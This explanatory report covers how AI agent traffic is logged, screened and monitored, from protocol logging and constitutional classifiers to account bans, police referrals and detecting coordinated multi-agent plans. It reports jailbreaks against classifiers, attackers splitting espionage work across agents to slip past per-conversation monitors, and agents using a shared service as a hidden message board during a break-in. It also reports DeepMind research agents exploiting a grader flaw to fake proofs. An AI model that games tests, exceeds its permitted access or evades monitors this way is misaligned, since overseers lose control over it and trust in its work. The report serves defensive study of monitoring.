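The July version also began to phase out an MCP feature called Logging, which servers used to send messages about their operation to the client. The change is less drastic than the name suggests, and the feature will keep working for at least a year. Developers of new remote servers should instead use OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what software does. This is reasonable engineering, but it will leave MCP without a logging feature of its own, and each developer decides what to record.

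As a result, logs differ from one product to the next. Chu finds that existing agent software keeps inconsistent records of tool calls, and that these records were not designed for audits. Chu cites a test in which every product lost at least 30 percent of the evidence needed to reconstruct what caused what, and proposes a minimum set of fields for every product's logs. For A2A, Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an add-on that lists the steps an agent took. The add-on could fill the gap at step 4 in the laboratory's order, but the supplier would have to install it and be willing to share the list.

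Some traffic never reaches a gateway. When an MCP server runs on the same computer as the host application, the two programs exchange messages without using the network. According to the Model Context Protocol's 2025 documentation, the host captures the server's log messages in this case, so the record stays on that computer. The university could collect such records from the machines it manages, but nobody routinely collects them from home computers.

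An agent that can operate a browser can also order from the supplier's ordinary website without using MCP or A2A. An organisation can limit this by making the gateway its agents' only route to the outside. Blycha and colleagues mention one such product, launched by the chip company NVIDIA in September 2026, which confines each agent to a sandbox and can quarantine one that tries to leave. Such barriers need constant testing, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service they had permission to use.

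Strict blocking can reduce what the logs cover. Otsuka and colleagues describe employees who use agents for legitimate work without company credentials for them. When the gateway refuses these agents, the employees may move them to channels that nobody logs. Making credentials easier to get would help, but if they are too easy to get, they no longer keep out dangerous agents.

### How many organisations keep such logs in 2026

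Both protocols have spread quickly. Developers download MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold increase since the start of the year. One developer can account for many downloads, so these figures measure growth better than the number of users. Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A. None of these figures measures how many calls anyone logs.

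Surveys suggest that monitoring lags well behind. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, which sells gateways and so has an interest in such findings. Only 24.4 percent of organisations in the survey reported full visibility into communication between their agents, and on average they actively monitored or secured 47.1 percent of their deployed agents. Chu cites separate research with a similar result, in which fewer than 20 percent of the companies surveyed monitored their agents' behaviour from one session to the next. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that no single standard for sharing audit records between organisations had been widely adopted.

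Better products could close much of this gap within a company, but not between companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Where one organisation governs all the agents, it can impose a gateway and a log format on them. Where several organisations share an environment such as a marketplace under agreed rules, they can make logging a condition of entry. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and the available controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

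The university and its supplier could agree to use the same trace IDs and to share their logs with each other after an accident. But if agents split a dangerous order among several suppliers, each supplier's log would accurately show one harmless sale. Neither MCP nor A2A provides for anyone to compare the logs, and A2A has no standard registry of agents where an investigator could look up whose logs to request.

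## Screening by the companies that run the models

In the laboratory's DNA order, the university's log and the supplier's log each record one side. The AI company that runs the purchasing agent's model (the provider) can read nearly everything on the university's side, including each tool call as the model writes it, but it can't see what the university's software does with the call. If the supplier's sales agent runs on the same provider's models, the provider can read the supplier's side too.

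The provider can also act on what it sees by refusing a request, cutting off an answer halfway or closing the account, which stops every agent the customer runs there. It can examine the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes, which a gateway outside the company cannot do. No other existing capture point combines these powers, and the large providers already use them to screen their own traffic.

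### A cheap check on all traffic

Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" check conversations with its Claude models against written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial conversations, then trains the classifiers on them.

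In the first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer. The company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they also added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

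Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic reduced the cost. They compared four systems, and paid outsiders to attack each one:

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One check of prompt and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
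| A small model checks everything, a larger one checks what it flags | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe checks everything, a larger model checks what it flags | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Reading the prompt and answer together made the check harder to fool, since some answers look harmless without the question, but it took 50% more computation. An updated, more efficient classifier alone cut that total to about a third, and checking in two stages brought it below a fifth. The first stage sends flagged exchanges to a second check instead of refusing them, so it can be crude and raise many false alarms without annoying users.

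The last system replaces the small model with a probe, a simple formula that turns numbers Claude already computes internally into a score for how harmful the conversation looks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm.

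In December 2025 Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, in which a new system classifies live traffic without affecting it. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second stage. That stage combined the probe's score with the larger classifier's, and the result would have led to refusals in 0.05 percent of cases. Anthropic estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4 traffic requires roughly 1 percent more computing. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is about 0.8 percent.

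The fall in cost is the best-supported of these results. Anthropic also advertises an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but when Cunningham and colleagues retested the older type of system, it refused only 0.073 percent of real traffic. Most of the drop therefore came from something other than the new design. The new design also refuses slightly more traffic than the two-stage system without a probe.

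The evidence on detection is encouraging but thin. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours of work and found one "serious weakness", an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. At the older system's rate they would have found about four, so the improvement depends on a difference of about three weaknesses. These tests measure how hard the system is to break, but not its sensitivity, the share of dangerous messages it flags in ordinary use, because nobody knows how many it missed.

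It is therefore practical for a provider to check everything automatically for a narrow list of topics. Each additional danger would need its own rules, training examples and tests, and some dangers are harder to describe than a forbidden recipe.

### Sampling and risk tiers

Companies that monitor computer networks faced the same problem of volume earlier. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) recommends two of their solutions, one of which is sampling. With tools such as NetFlow, a standard for summarising network traffic, an operator can record one packet in 1,000 and still learn which machines exchange the most data.

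Sampling is much better at detecting frequent behaviour than rare events. A provider that checks one message in 1,000 will miss a single dangerous message 99.9 percent of the time. If an agent sends 3,000 similar messages, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The provider could notice that thousands of agents had started posting to an unfamiliar website, but would almost certainly miss a single order for a dangerous DNA fragment.

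The other solution is to divide activities into risk tiers and monitor the riskier ones more closely. Srikumar and Nguyen contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. Providers can also sort by topic. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to decide whether a conversation concerns biology, and runs a check that takes more compute only if it does.

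Tiers depend on somebody judging the risk correctly in advance. OpenAI was not running its monitors of written reasoning on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, although the agents in those tests were practising how to attack software. Srikumar and Nguyen add that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. They also report that the share of agents' tools that can take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27 percent in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. A tier assigned when an agent could only read may therefore soon be out of date.

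### From a flag to a ban

A refusal ends one exchange. To deal with the person behind it, a provider has to look at the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company does this for violence:

1. Automated systems look for signs of danger. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones.
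2. Trained staff read the flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on.
3. If they find a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account, along with any others it can link to the same user. The user can appeal.
4. In a small number of cases, investigators assess the risk of real-world harm against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
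5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

OpenAI has since added milder measures. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such chats. Anthropic can also warn a user or suspend an account before closing it.

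Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The 2026 figure averages about 63,000 bans a day, so people can hardly have reviewed each case. The figure is a poor measure of danger because Anthropic bans accounts for breaking any of its terms, including its rules on which countries it serves.

Users appealed 398,000 of the recent bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or nearly 11 percent of those appealed, up from about 3 percent in early 2025. The rise might mean that the bans had become less accurate or that the appeals process had become fairer. Neither percentage is an error rate for all bans, because most banned users never appealed. Some of them had presumably broken the rules, and others may have opened an account elsewhere.

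### What providers publish about misuse

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the report's cases fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud, and illicit distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic banned the accounts and in some cases shared what it had learned with the authorities and other companies.

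These investigations also improve the automated checks. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers and probes to look for the behaviour of the most dangerous users. Some investigations begin with outside partners or public information, which Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists among the team's sources, so the published cases overstate what screening alone can find.

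OpenAI's February 2026 report describes accounts linked to romance scams, fake law firms and Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). One user asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. Those requests revealed a much larger effort to OpenAI, which would have learned far less if it had only blocked bad requests and kept no record of them.

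Each company chooses which cases to describe, and none can count the misuse it missed.

### When a company tells the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account in British Columbia. The user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026). Some wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI saw no credible and imminent plan, so it closed the account without reporting it. In February 2026 the user killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge.

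OpenAI told a Canadian radio station that it had a high threshold for reporting users because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). After the shooting, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had already loosened its criteria. A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time, and OpenAI would have reported the attacker's account under the new criteria. The company did not discover the attacker's second account until after her name became public.

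It is uncertain whether a report would have prevented the attack. Police already knew about the attacker's mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home, though the guns were later returned, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*. A report would have given police a recent warning, but they would still have had to decide what to do.

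OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of the year. OpenAI may now contact the police about users' chats more often than governments request them.

Rijo describes one referral that led to an arrest in Brazil, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* describes four US cases. With Tumbler Ridge, they show how widely the outcomes vary:

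| Place and date of the chat | What the user wrote | How it reached the police | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, 2025 | Scenes of gun violence, to ChatGPT | OpenAI did not report it before the attack | Eight people killed |
| Florida, March 2026 | Talk of killing an ex-girlfriend, to ChatGPT | OpenAI told the FBI | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| Brazil, 2026 | Alleged plans to kill his son and attack police, to ChatGPT | OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil | 54 days in custody, then release with an electronic tag |
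| San Antonio, August 2026 | Questions about a shooting at a nearby school, to Claude | The FBI alerted local police | Arrest on a felony charge |
| San Francisco, August 2026 | A threat against Anthropic's chief executive, to Claude | Anthropic told the police | No arrest or charge |
| Florida, September 2026 | A threat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, to Claude | Anthropic told the police | Felony charge |

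None of the five reported cases proves that the police prevented an attack. OpenAI says its referrals help disrupt violent plots, but Rijo points out that the company has not published how many led to arrests or charges, or which countries received them. The cases that reach the news are probably not typical.

Two of the cases also raise questions about using chats as evidence. The Brazilian suspect denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators the suspect's messages without ChatGPT's replies. A court might read a violent message differently if the chatbot had encouraged it or if it was part of a story they were writing together. In the second Florida case, the user reportedly treated Claude as a diary. The law she is accused of breaking covers threats made in a way that lets another person see them, and she may not have expected anybody to read hers. Business Today's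 *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* reports that an automatic flag sent the entry to a human reviewer, who judged the threat credible.

### What US law allows and what a mandate would change

The main federal law on this subject, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) of 1986, restricts companies' access to their users' communications. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) identifies several exceptions that matter to AI providers. A company may monitor communications with the user's consent, in the ordinary course of its business, or to protect its own rights and property. Providers usually seek consent through their privacy policies, although lawyers often question whether that is enough.

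The law lets a provider give the government data in response to valid legal process, such as a warrant, or voluntarily if it reasonably believes that somebody is in immediate danger of death or serious physical injury. The law does not clearly require a warning in such an emergency, so each company writes its own rule. OpenAI's test of imminent and credible risk is close to the legal standard for emergencies. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, also allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property. For that, the company would need a different legal basis, such as consent.

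Lawsuits are pressuring companies to report more. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Florida had sued in June over a 2025 university shooting. If such claims succeed, companies will risk damages by staying silent, so reporting doubtful cases will look safer.

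A government could also impose a duty directly. De Mello Barreto's first model is the law on child sexual abuse material, under which online services must report what they find to a national clearing house but do not have to look for it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Courts have upheld this law because companies remain free not to search. If the state ordered them to search, they might count as its agents, and constitutional limits on state searches could then apply. But if the duty is only to report, a company can avoid it by not looking.

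De Mello Barreto's other model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of customers and transactions and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records and because the duty covered particular kinds of transaction. An AI version might require providers to keep records of attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure, and forbid them to send the government everyone else's conversations in bulk. He cautions that courts may demand stronger protection for chats than for bank records, because people tell chatbots about their private thoughts and relationships.

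Under any of these mandates, companies would lose some of their freedom to decide what to look for. Users might gain clearer limits on what companies can disclose, because those limits now depend on how each company reads the law.

### Where one company's view ends

Each provider sees only its own traffic, so users can move to a competitor after a ban or divide a project among several models from the start. The UK's Southport Inquiry, which is examining violence-fixated attackers, heard of more than 30 mass-casualty cases involving 11 different AI models, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. Companies share some intelligence, but de Mello Barreto argues that they need a central reporting system to warn one another about suspicious users. Such a system would also spread mistakes, since a user could lose access to every major model because of one company's false alarm. It also would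 not cover people who run open-weight models privately.

Contracts can limit screening further. Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers after processing them. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but reviewers have little or no history to read, and later investigators may find nothing. Anthropic says a US agency can ask it to preserve a user's data for 90 days, but this can't recover data it has already deleted. Hospitals, law firms and banks have good reasons to want these agreements, and their AI agents may also handle the most consequential tasks.

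A provider also has to judge its own customers. Closing a large customer's account loses the provider revenue, while ignoring a threat may bring a lawsuit, and neither has much to do with how dangerous the customer is. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic had to assess a threat against its own chief executive. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer quoted by The Straits Times, warns against letting AI companies become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement".

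Outsiders have little information with which to check these judgements. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats it ends automatically.

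## Recognising a coordinated plan across many messages

The classifiers that AI providers run on all their traffic mostly check one conversation at a time. This works when a single conversation contains something forbidden, such as instructions for a chemical weapon, but much less well when somebody divides a harmful job among several agents or accounts, because each part may be a request that thousands of honest customers also make.

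### Five ordinary requests

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who obtain remote jobs under false identities. They ask an AI model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, and the model helps because each request looks normal. Suppose that five accounts at one AI company send these invented requests within a fortnight:

| Account | Request | Innocent explanation |
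|---|---|---|
| A | A cover letter for Daniel, who wants a remote programming job | Daniel is looking for work |
| B | A cover letter for Marcus, who wants a similar job elsewhere | Marcus is looking for work |
| C | Answers to likely questions in Daniel's interview | A friend is helping him prepare |
| D | A note asking Daniel's new employer to send his laptop to 14 Mill Lane | Daniel has moved |
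| E | A note asking Marcus's new employer to send his laptop to 14 Mill Lane | Marcus is staying with somebody |

No sensible screen would flag any of these alone. Together they suggest that one group may be running both applications, and that Daniel and Marcus may not exist. But Daniel and Marcus might also be two programmers who share a house, so the pattern justifies a closer look, not a ban.

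The five requests are not independent, since most people who want a cover letter also have interviews to prepare for. If they were independent, and each were three times as common among fraudsters as among other customers, the whole set would be 3⁵ = 243 times as common among fraudsters. The real ratio is lower, and nearly all the evidence is in the shared address, which a screen can detect only by comparing accounts.

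*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally states the problem as one in which no single agent's record implies the harmful plan *h*, but the union of the records does. A monitor that reads each agent's record separately is then no better able to detect the plan than one that reads each message separately.

Attackers have already exploited this weakness. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage by giving harmless-looking parts of the work to different agents. Anthropic identified the campaign later by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Anderson concludes more generally in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has, so testing the members one by one is not enough.

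### Comparing requests from different accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, measured how much an ordinary monitor misses. At modest false-positive rates, their monitor caught essentially every attack that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20 percent of attacks divided among accounts. They then built a monitor that remembers earlier requests:

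1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A program turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and adds it to the closest cluster of earlier requests from any account.
3. The program adds up the *k* highest scores in the cluster. If the sum passes a threshold, it calls in a language model. A high score for the new request alone can also trigger this step.
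4. The language model reads the most suspicious requests in the cluster together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

Several moderate scores can together trigger a review that none would trigger alone. The program compares each request with the cluster centres instead of with every earlier request, and about 99 percent of traffic passes with almost no extra delay.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | What the monitor examines | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
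|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Many accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Many accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The improvement is moderate, and Brown and colleagues found that it shrinks as the volume of harmless traffic grows very large. They simulated the traffic and tested only cybersecurity tasks. They also counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, even if the rest went through.

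This kind of monitor has to process the content of every request, and it can refuse a customer's request partly because of what strangers wrote. During testing, ambiguous requests stayed in the clusters too long and caused many false alarms. Brown and colleagues reduced these by changing how the monitor selects evidence.

### Who contacts whom

A screener could instead start with metadata, building a graph in which each agent is a node and an edge joins two agents that have been in contact. It would then look for unusual clusters, suspicious timing and signs of a shared goal, and read content only where it found them, so most messages would remain unread.

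A traffic matrix is a simple way to store such a graph. Each row is a sender, each column is a receiver, and each cell holds the number of messages between them. Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, also count messages that fail to arrive. They write each cell as *v* + *u*i, where *v* is the number delivered, *u* is the number that failed, and i is the square root of −1, which here just keeps the two counts apart. Suppose the university laboratory's purchasing agent coordinates three sub-agents, which should normally communicate only with the coordinator:

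| From / to | Coordinator | Stock checker | Price finder | Order placer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordinator** | 0 | 20 | 18 | 6 |
| **Stock checker** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Price finder** | 17 + 1i | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Order placer** | 6 | 0 + 14i | 0 | 0 |

Two cells stand out. The price finder sent nine messages straight to the order placer, bypassing the coordinator. The order placer tried and failed 14 times to reach the stock checker, which a count of delivered messages would not have shown. Neither proves wrongdoing, since the price finder may have found a quicker way to pass on prices and the order placer may have had an old address.

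Tsoukatos and colleagues tested their method only in a simulator, where a coordinating agent sent others to explore a map. In the basic version, a simple rule rather than a language model chose each destination. They compared four ways of organising the agents, and a chain of command was clearly visible in the matrix. None of the four runs included an attack, so the work shows what normal patterns look like but leaves for later the question of how often a monitor would catch an abnormal one.

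The method should at least work for large numbers of agents. A matrix for a million agents has a trillion cells, but if each agent contacts 50 others, only 50 million cells are nonzero, and the software stores only those.

A matrix of senders and receivers can still miss that agents are using a shared service as a message board. In the Hugging Face incident, it would have shown many agents contacting a software service they had permission to use. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of teams of coding agents, solves this with a graph that includes files as well as agents as nodes. If one agent writes to a file and six others later read it, the graph connects all seven, however long the delay.

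Recognising a coordinated plan across many messages requires a record of what participants read as well as what they wrote. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) analysed the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, and inferred 907 groups of agents from what they had written. The wiki's operator later published a log of more than five million requests, which showed which pages agents had asked for. Among newcomers who adopted the other agents' labels for posts, 40.2 percent had earlier requested pages containing such labels, compared with 31.7 percent of those who did not adopt them. Lütje first took this as evidence that the habit spread through reading, then withdrew the claim because the two groups might have differed in other ways. Even with a fairly complete log, investigators may be able to tell that agents behaved alike but not why.

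### Clusters and timing

Ordinary agents also form clusters. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) studied 626 agents on a network that Calin had built, where end-to-end encryption hid the content of all messages. He could see only which agents had agreed to accept messages from each other and what functions they claimed to have. On average, 37.3 percent of the possible links between an agent's contacts existed, whereas about 0.8 percent would be expected in a random network with the same number of links.

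A screen that flagged every group more tightly connected than chance would therefore flag much of the network. To avoid this, it would have to compare each group with similar harmless groups, which someone would first have to identify. Some clusters may also exist only because of how the agents were set up. Calin found many links between agents that had joined the network at about the same time.

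*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses timing to identify coordination in 30 days of data on 11,874 agents from Moltbook, the social network for agents. It counts an episode of coordination when at least *k* different agents respond to the same post or comment within Δ minutes. Agents that appear in many of the same episodes get a stronger link, which helps to distinguish groups that regularly act together from agents that respond at the same time by chance. More than 98 percent of episodes lasted less than a day, so nearly all of them would be over by the time of a weekly review.

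A post can meet this definition simply because it is popular. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that their labels are not established facts, and that fan communities and grassroots campaigns can produce the same pattern.

Other methods flag agents whose messages differ from those of the agents around them. *SAIGuard* (2026) includes one such method in its comparison of ways to detect harmful agents within a team. This approach suits cases where one hijacked agent misleads an honest team. If the team as a whole is pursuing a harmful plan, the method may instead flag an agent that objects.

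### An exploit that spread in 27 minutes

Google DeepMind's 2026 paper *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* shows that a screening system may have little time to recognise a coordinated plan. According to Clark, DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematics problems, told them not to cheat and provided a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library. The library automatically published every proof the grading program accepted.

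The agents had solved 37 problems in 57 minutes when one of them found a flaw in the grader. Its false proofs went into the library, where other agents studied and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. Each problem went to whichever agent submitted first, so honest agents lost problems to those that cheated. Some honest agents began cheating too after they saw that nobody was punishing it.

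| Response | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the exploit without hesitation | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Did not notice | 62% |

The objectors warned other agents, boycotted the exercise and filed bug reports, some of which suggested how to repair the grader. The reports went to a feedback channel nobody was watching. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* says that the researchers read the bug reports only afterwards, and that the cheating recurred in independent runs.

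OpenAI now aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. The cheating at DeepMind would have been over by then. Stopping something this fast requires an automatic response, such as temporarily halting new entries in the library. It also requires a better signal than the rate of accepted proofs, which only about doubled, from 0.65 to 1.26 a minute.

The objections show the value of open channels. Agents could see the fraud because the library displayed everyone's proofs, and they could warn one another on the bulletin board. Without those channels, the exploit might have spread more slowly, but there would have been less to audit. The easiest improvement would have been for someone to read the agents' complaints. The DeepMind researchers recommend channels that both people and agents can inspect, along with ways for agents to dispute a result or remove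 a fraudulent one.

It would be unwise to expect a quarter of agents to object in other settings, since hardly any of the agents in the Hugging Face attack considered alerting a human. But Anderson points out that those agents probably found the message board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, whereas all of DeepMind's agents had access to the shared channels from the start.

### The work of reading one incident

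Once a graph has singled out a group, investigators have to work out what the group was doing. The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI shows how much work this can take. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of words or word-parts long. The message board's storage area contained about 20 million files and directories. The investigators pieced the messages together from about 1.2 million of these, whose names began with the two letters that the agents used to mark messages. Agents that labelled their messages less consistently would have been harder to follow.

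The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the investigators reconstructed it and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. To find out how much was missing, they tried to trace each of 100 randomly chosen messages to the agent that wrote it.

Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of AI access over six days on site, or about $300 per transcript. They call the AI analysts that did most of the reading "often-unreliable". One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages, which often left out the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but the inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

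They also knew from the start that an attack had taken place, and roughly when and where, but when a screener investigates an unusual cluster, there may be nothing to find.

### Linking records from several companies

Three clues, none of them designed for the purpose, connected OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face with Hugging Face's own. The first was stolen credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server, and an account on a third company's storage service that OpenAI had already linked to its agents.

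Linking records routinely would require shared identifiers, accurate clocks and a common format. Pairwise identifiers would prevent direct matching because each company sees a different one. Companies would also have to keep the records long enough to compare them, which zero-retention contracts may forbid.

The largest AI companies already share some information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that members of the Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. They may share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, but may use it only for safety and security. The Forum designed the arrangement to comply with competition law, and warns that companies will share less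 if sharing exposes them to penalties or lawsuits.

This helps when one company has already noticed something, such as a new way around its safeguards. If the five requests about Daniel and Marcus had gone to five different companies, none of them would have had anything to report. The companies would have to pool records of innocent-looking traffic to find such a plan, and nearly all of that traffic would in fact be innocent. A narrower system could compare only a few risky details, such as delivery addresses for controlled materials, and request the messages only when several records matched.

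### Teams, protests and markets

Much harmless activity is coordinated. Anthropic reports that groups of agents already work well on jobs that divide easily into parallel parts. A software team's agents may exchange thousands of messages in an hour, give one another orders and work on the same target.

Agents can also act together without any contact. When a supplier cuts its prices, hundreds of purchasing agents may place orders within minutes. Lütje notes that copies of one model may make the same choices simply because they are copies, so similar wording or timing is weak evidence of an agreement.

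Protest is hard to distinguish from manipulation. Suppose 200 tenants ask their agents to complain to the same landlord on the same evening. The graph would show a sudden burst of similar messages to one target, as it would if one person ran a campaign with 200 agents. Reliable identifiers could distinguish these cases by showing whether the agents acted for 200 people or one. But they would not distinguish a protest from a conspiracy among 200 people. To do that, a reviewer would have to read what the tenants had said to one another.

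*Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (University of British Columbia, 2026) quotes researchers who want platforms to monitor patterns of coordination in real time and verify accounts more strictly. One of them, Leyton-Brown, expects people to trust unknown voices on social media less as AI swarms spread, which could make it harder for grassroots messages to gain attention. A screen that held back every sudden burst of similar messages for review would delay real complaints from tenants along with the fake ones.

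## False alarms and the cost of reviewing them

A screen for coordinated plans will also flag software teams, protests and busy markets, and someone has to separate the real alarms from the false ones. When dangerous messages are very rare, almost all the alarms from even an accurate screen are false.

### Precision when danger is rare

The base rate, *b*, is the share of all screened messages that really are dangerous. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of dangerous messages that the screen flags, and the false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. Out of all messages, the screen therefore rightly flags a share *bs* and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*)*f*. Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alarm given a danger into the chance of a danger given an alarm, then gives the precision *P*, the share of flagged messages that really are dangerous:

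*P* = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

A hypothetical society sends 10 billion messages a day, 10 of which are dangerous. Its screen has a sensitivity of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Each day the screen raises 9.9 real alarms (0.99 × 10) and about 10 million false ones (0.001 × 10 billion), so about one alarm in a million is real.

The assumed false-positive rate is not especially pessimistic. In a trial on live traffic, Anthropic's cheapest screen, which covers only a narrow list of weapons topics, would have refused 0.05 percent of exchanges. At that rate, the society would still have 5 million false alarms a day.

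The number of false alarms also stays the same when dangerous messages become rarer. If the society had 10 dangerous messages a year instead of 10 a day, the screen would still raise about 10 million false alarms every day. Even with 10 a day, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a billion for half of the alarms to be real.

### When two checks make the same mistakes

The obvious remedy is to check every flagged message again. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the 10 million false alarms, leaving 10,000. It also misses about 1 percent of the real alarms, leaving 9.8.

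A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each alarm can review 48 in an eight-hour day, so 10,000 alarms a day would require about 210 full-time reviewers, before allowing for weekends, holidays and training. A large country could easily afford that.

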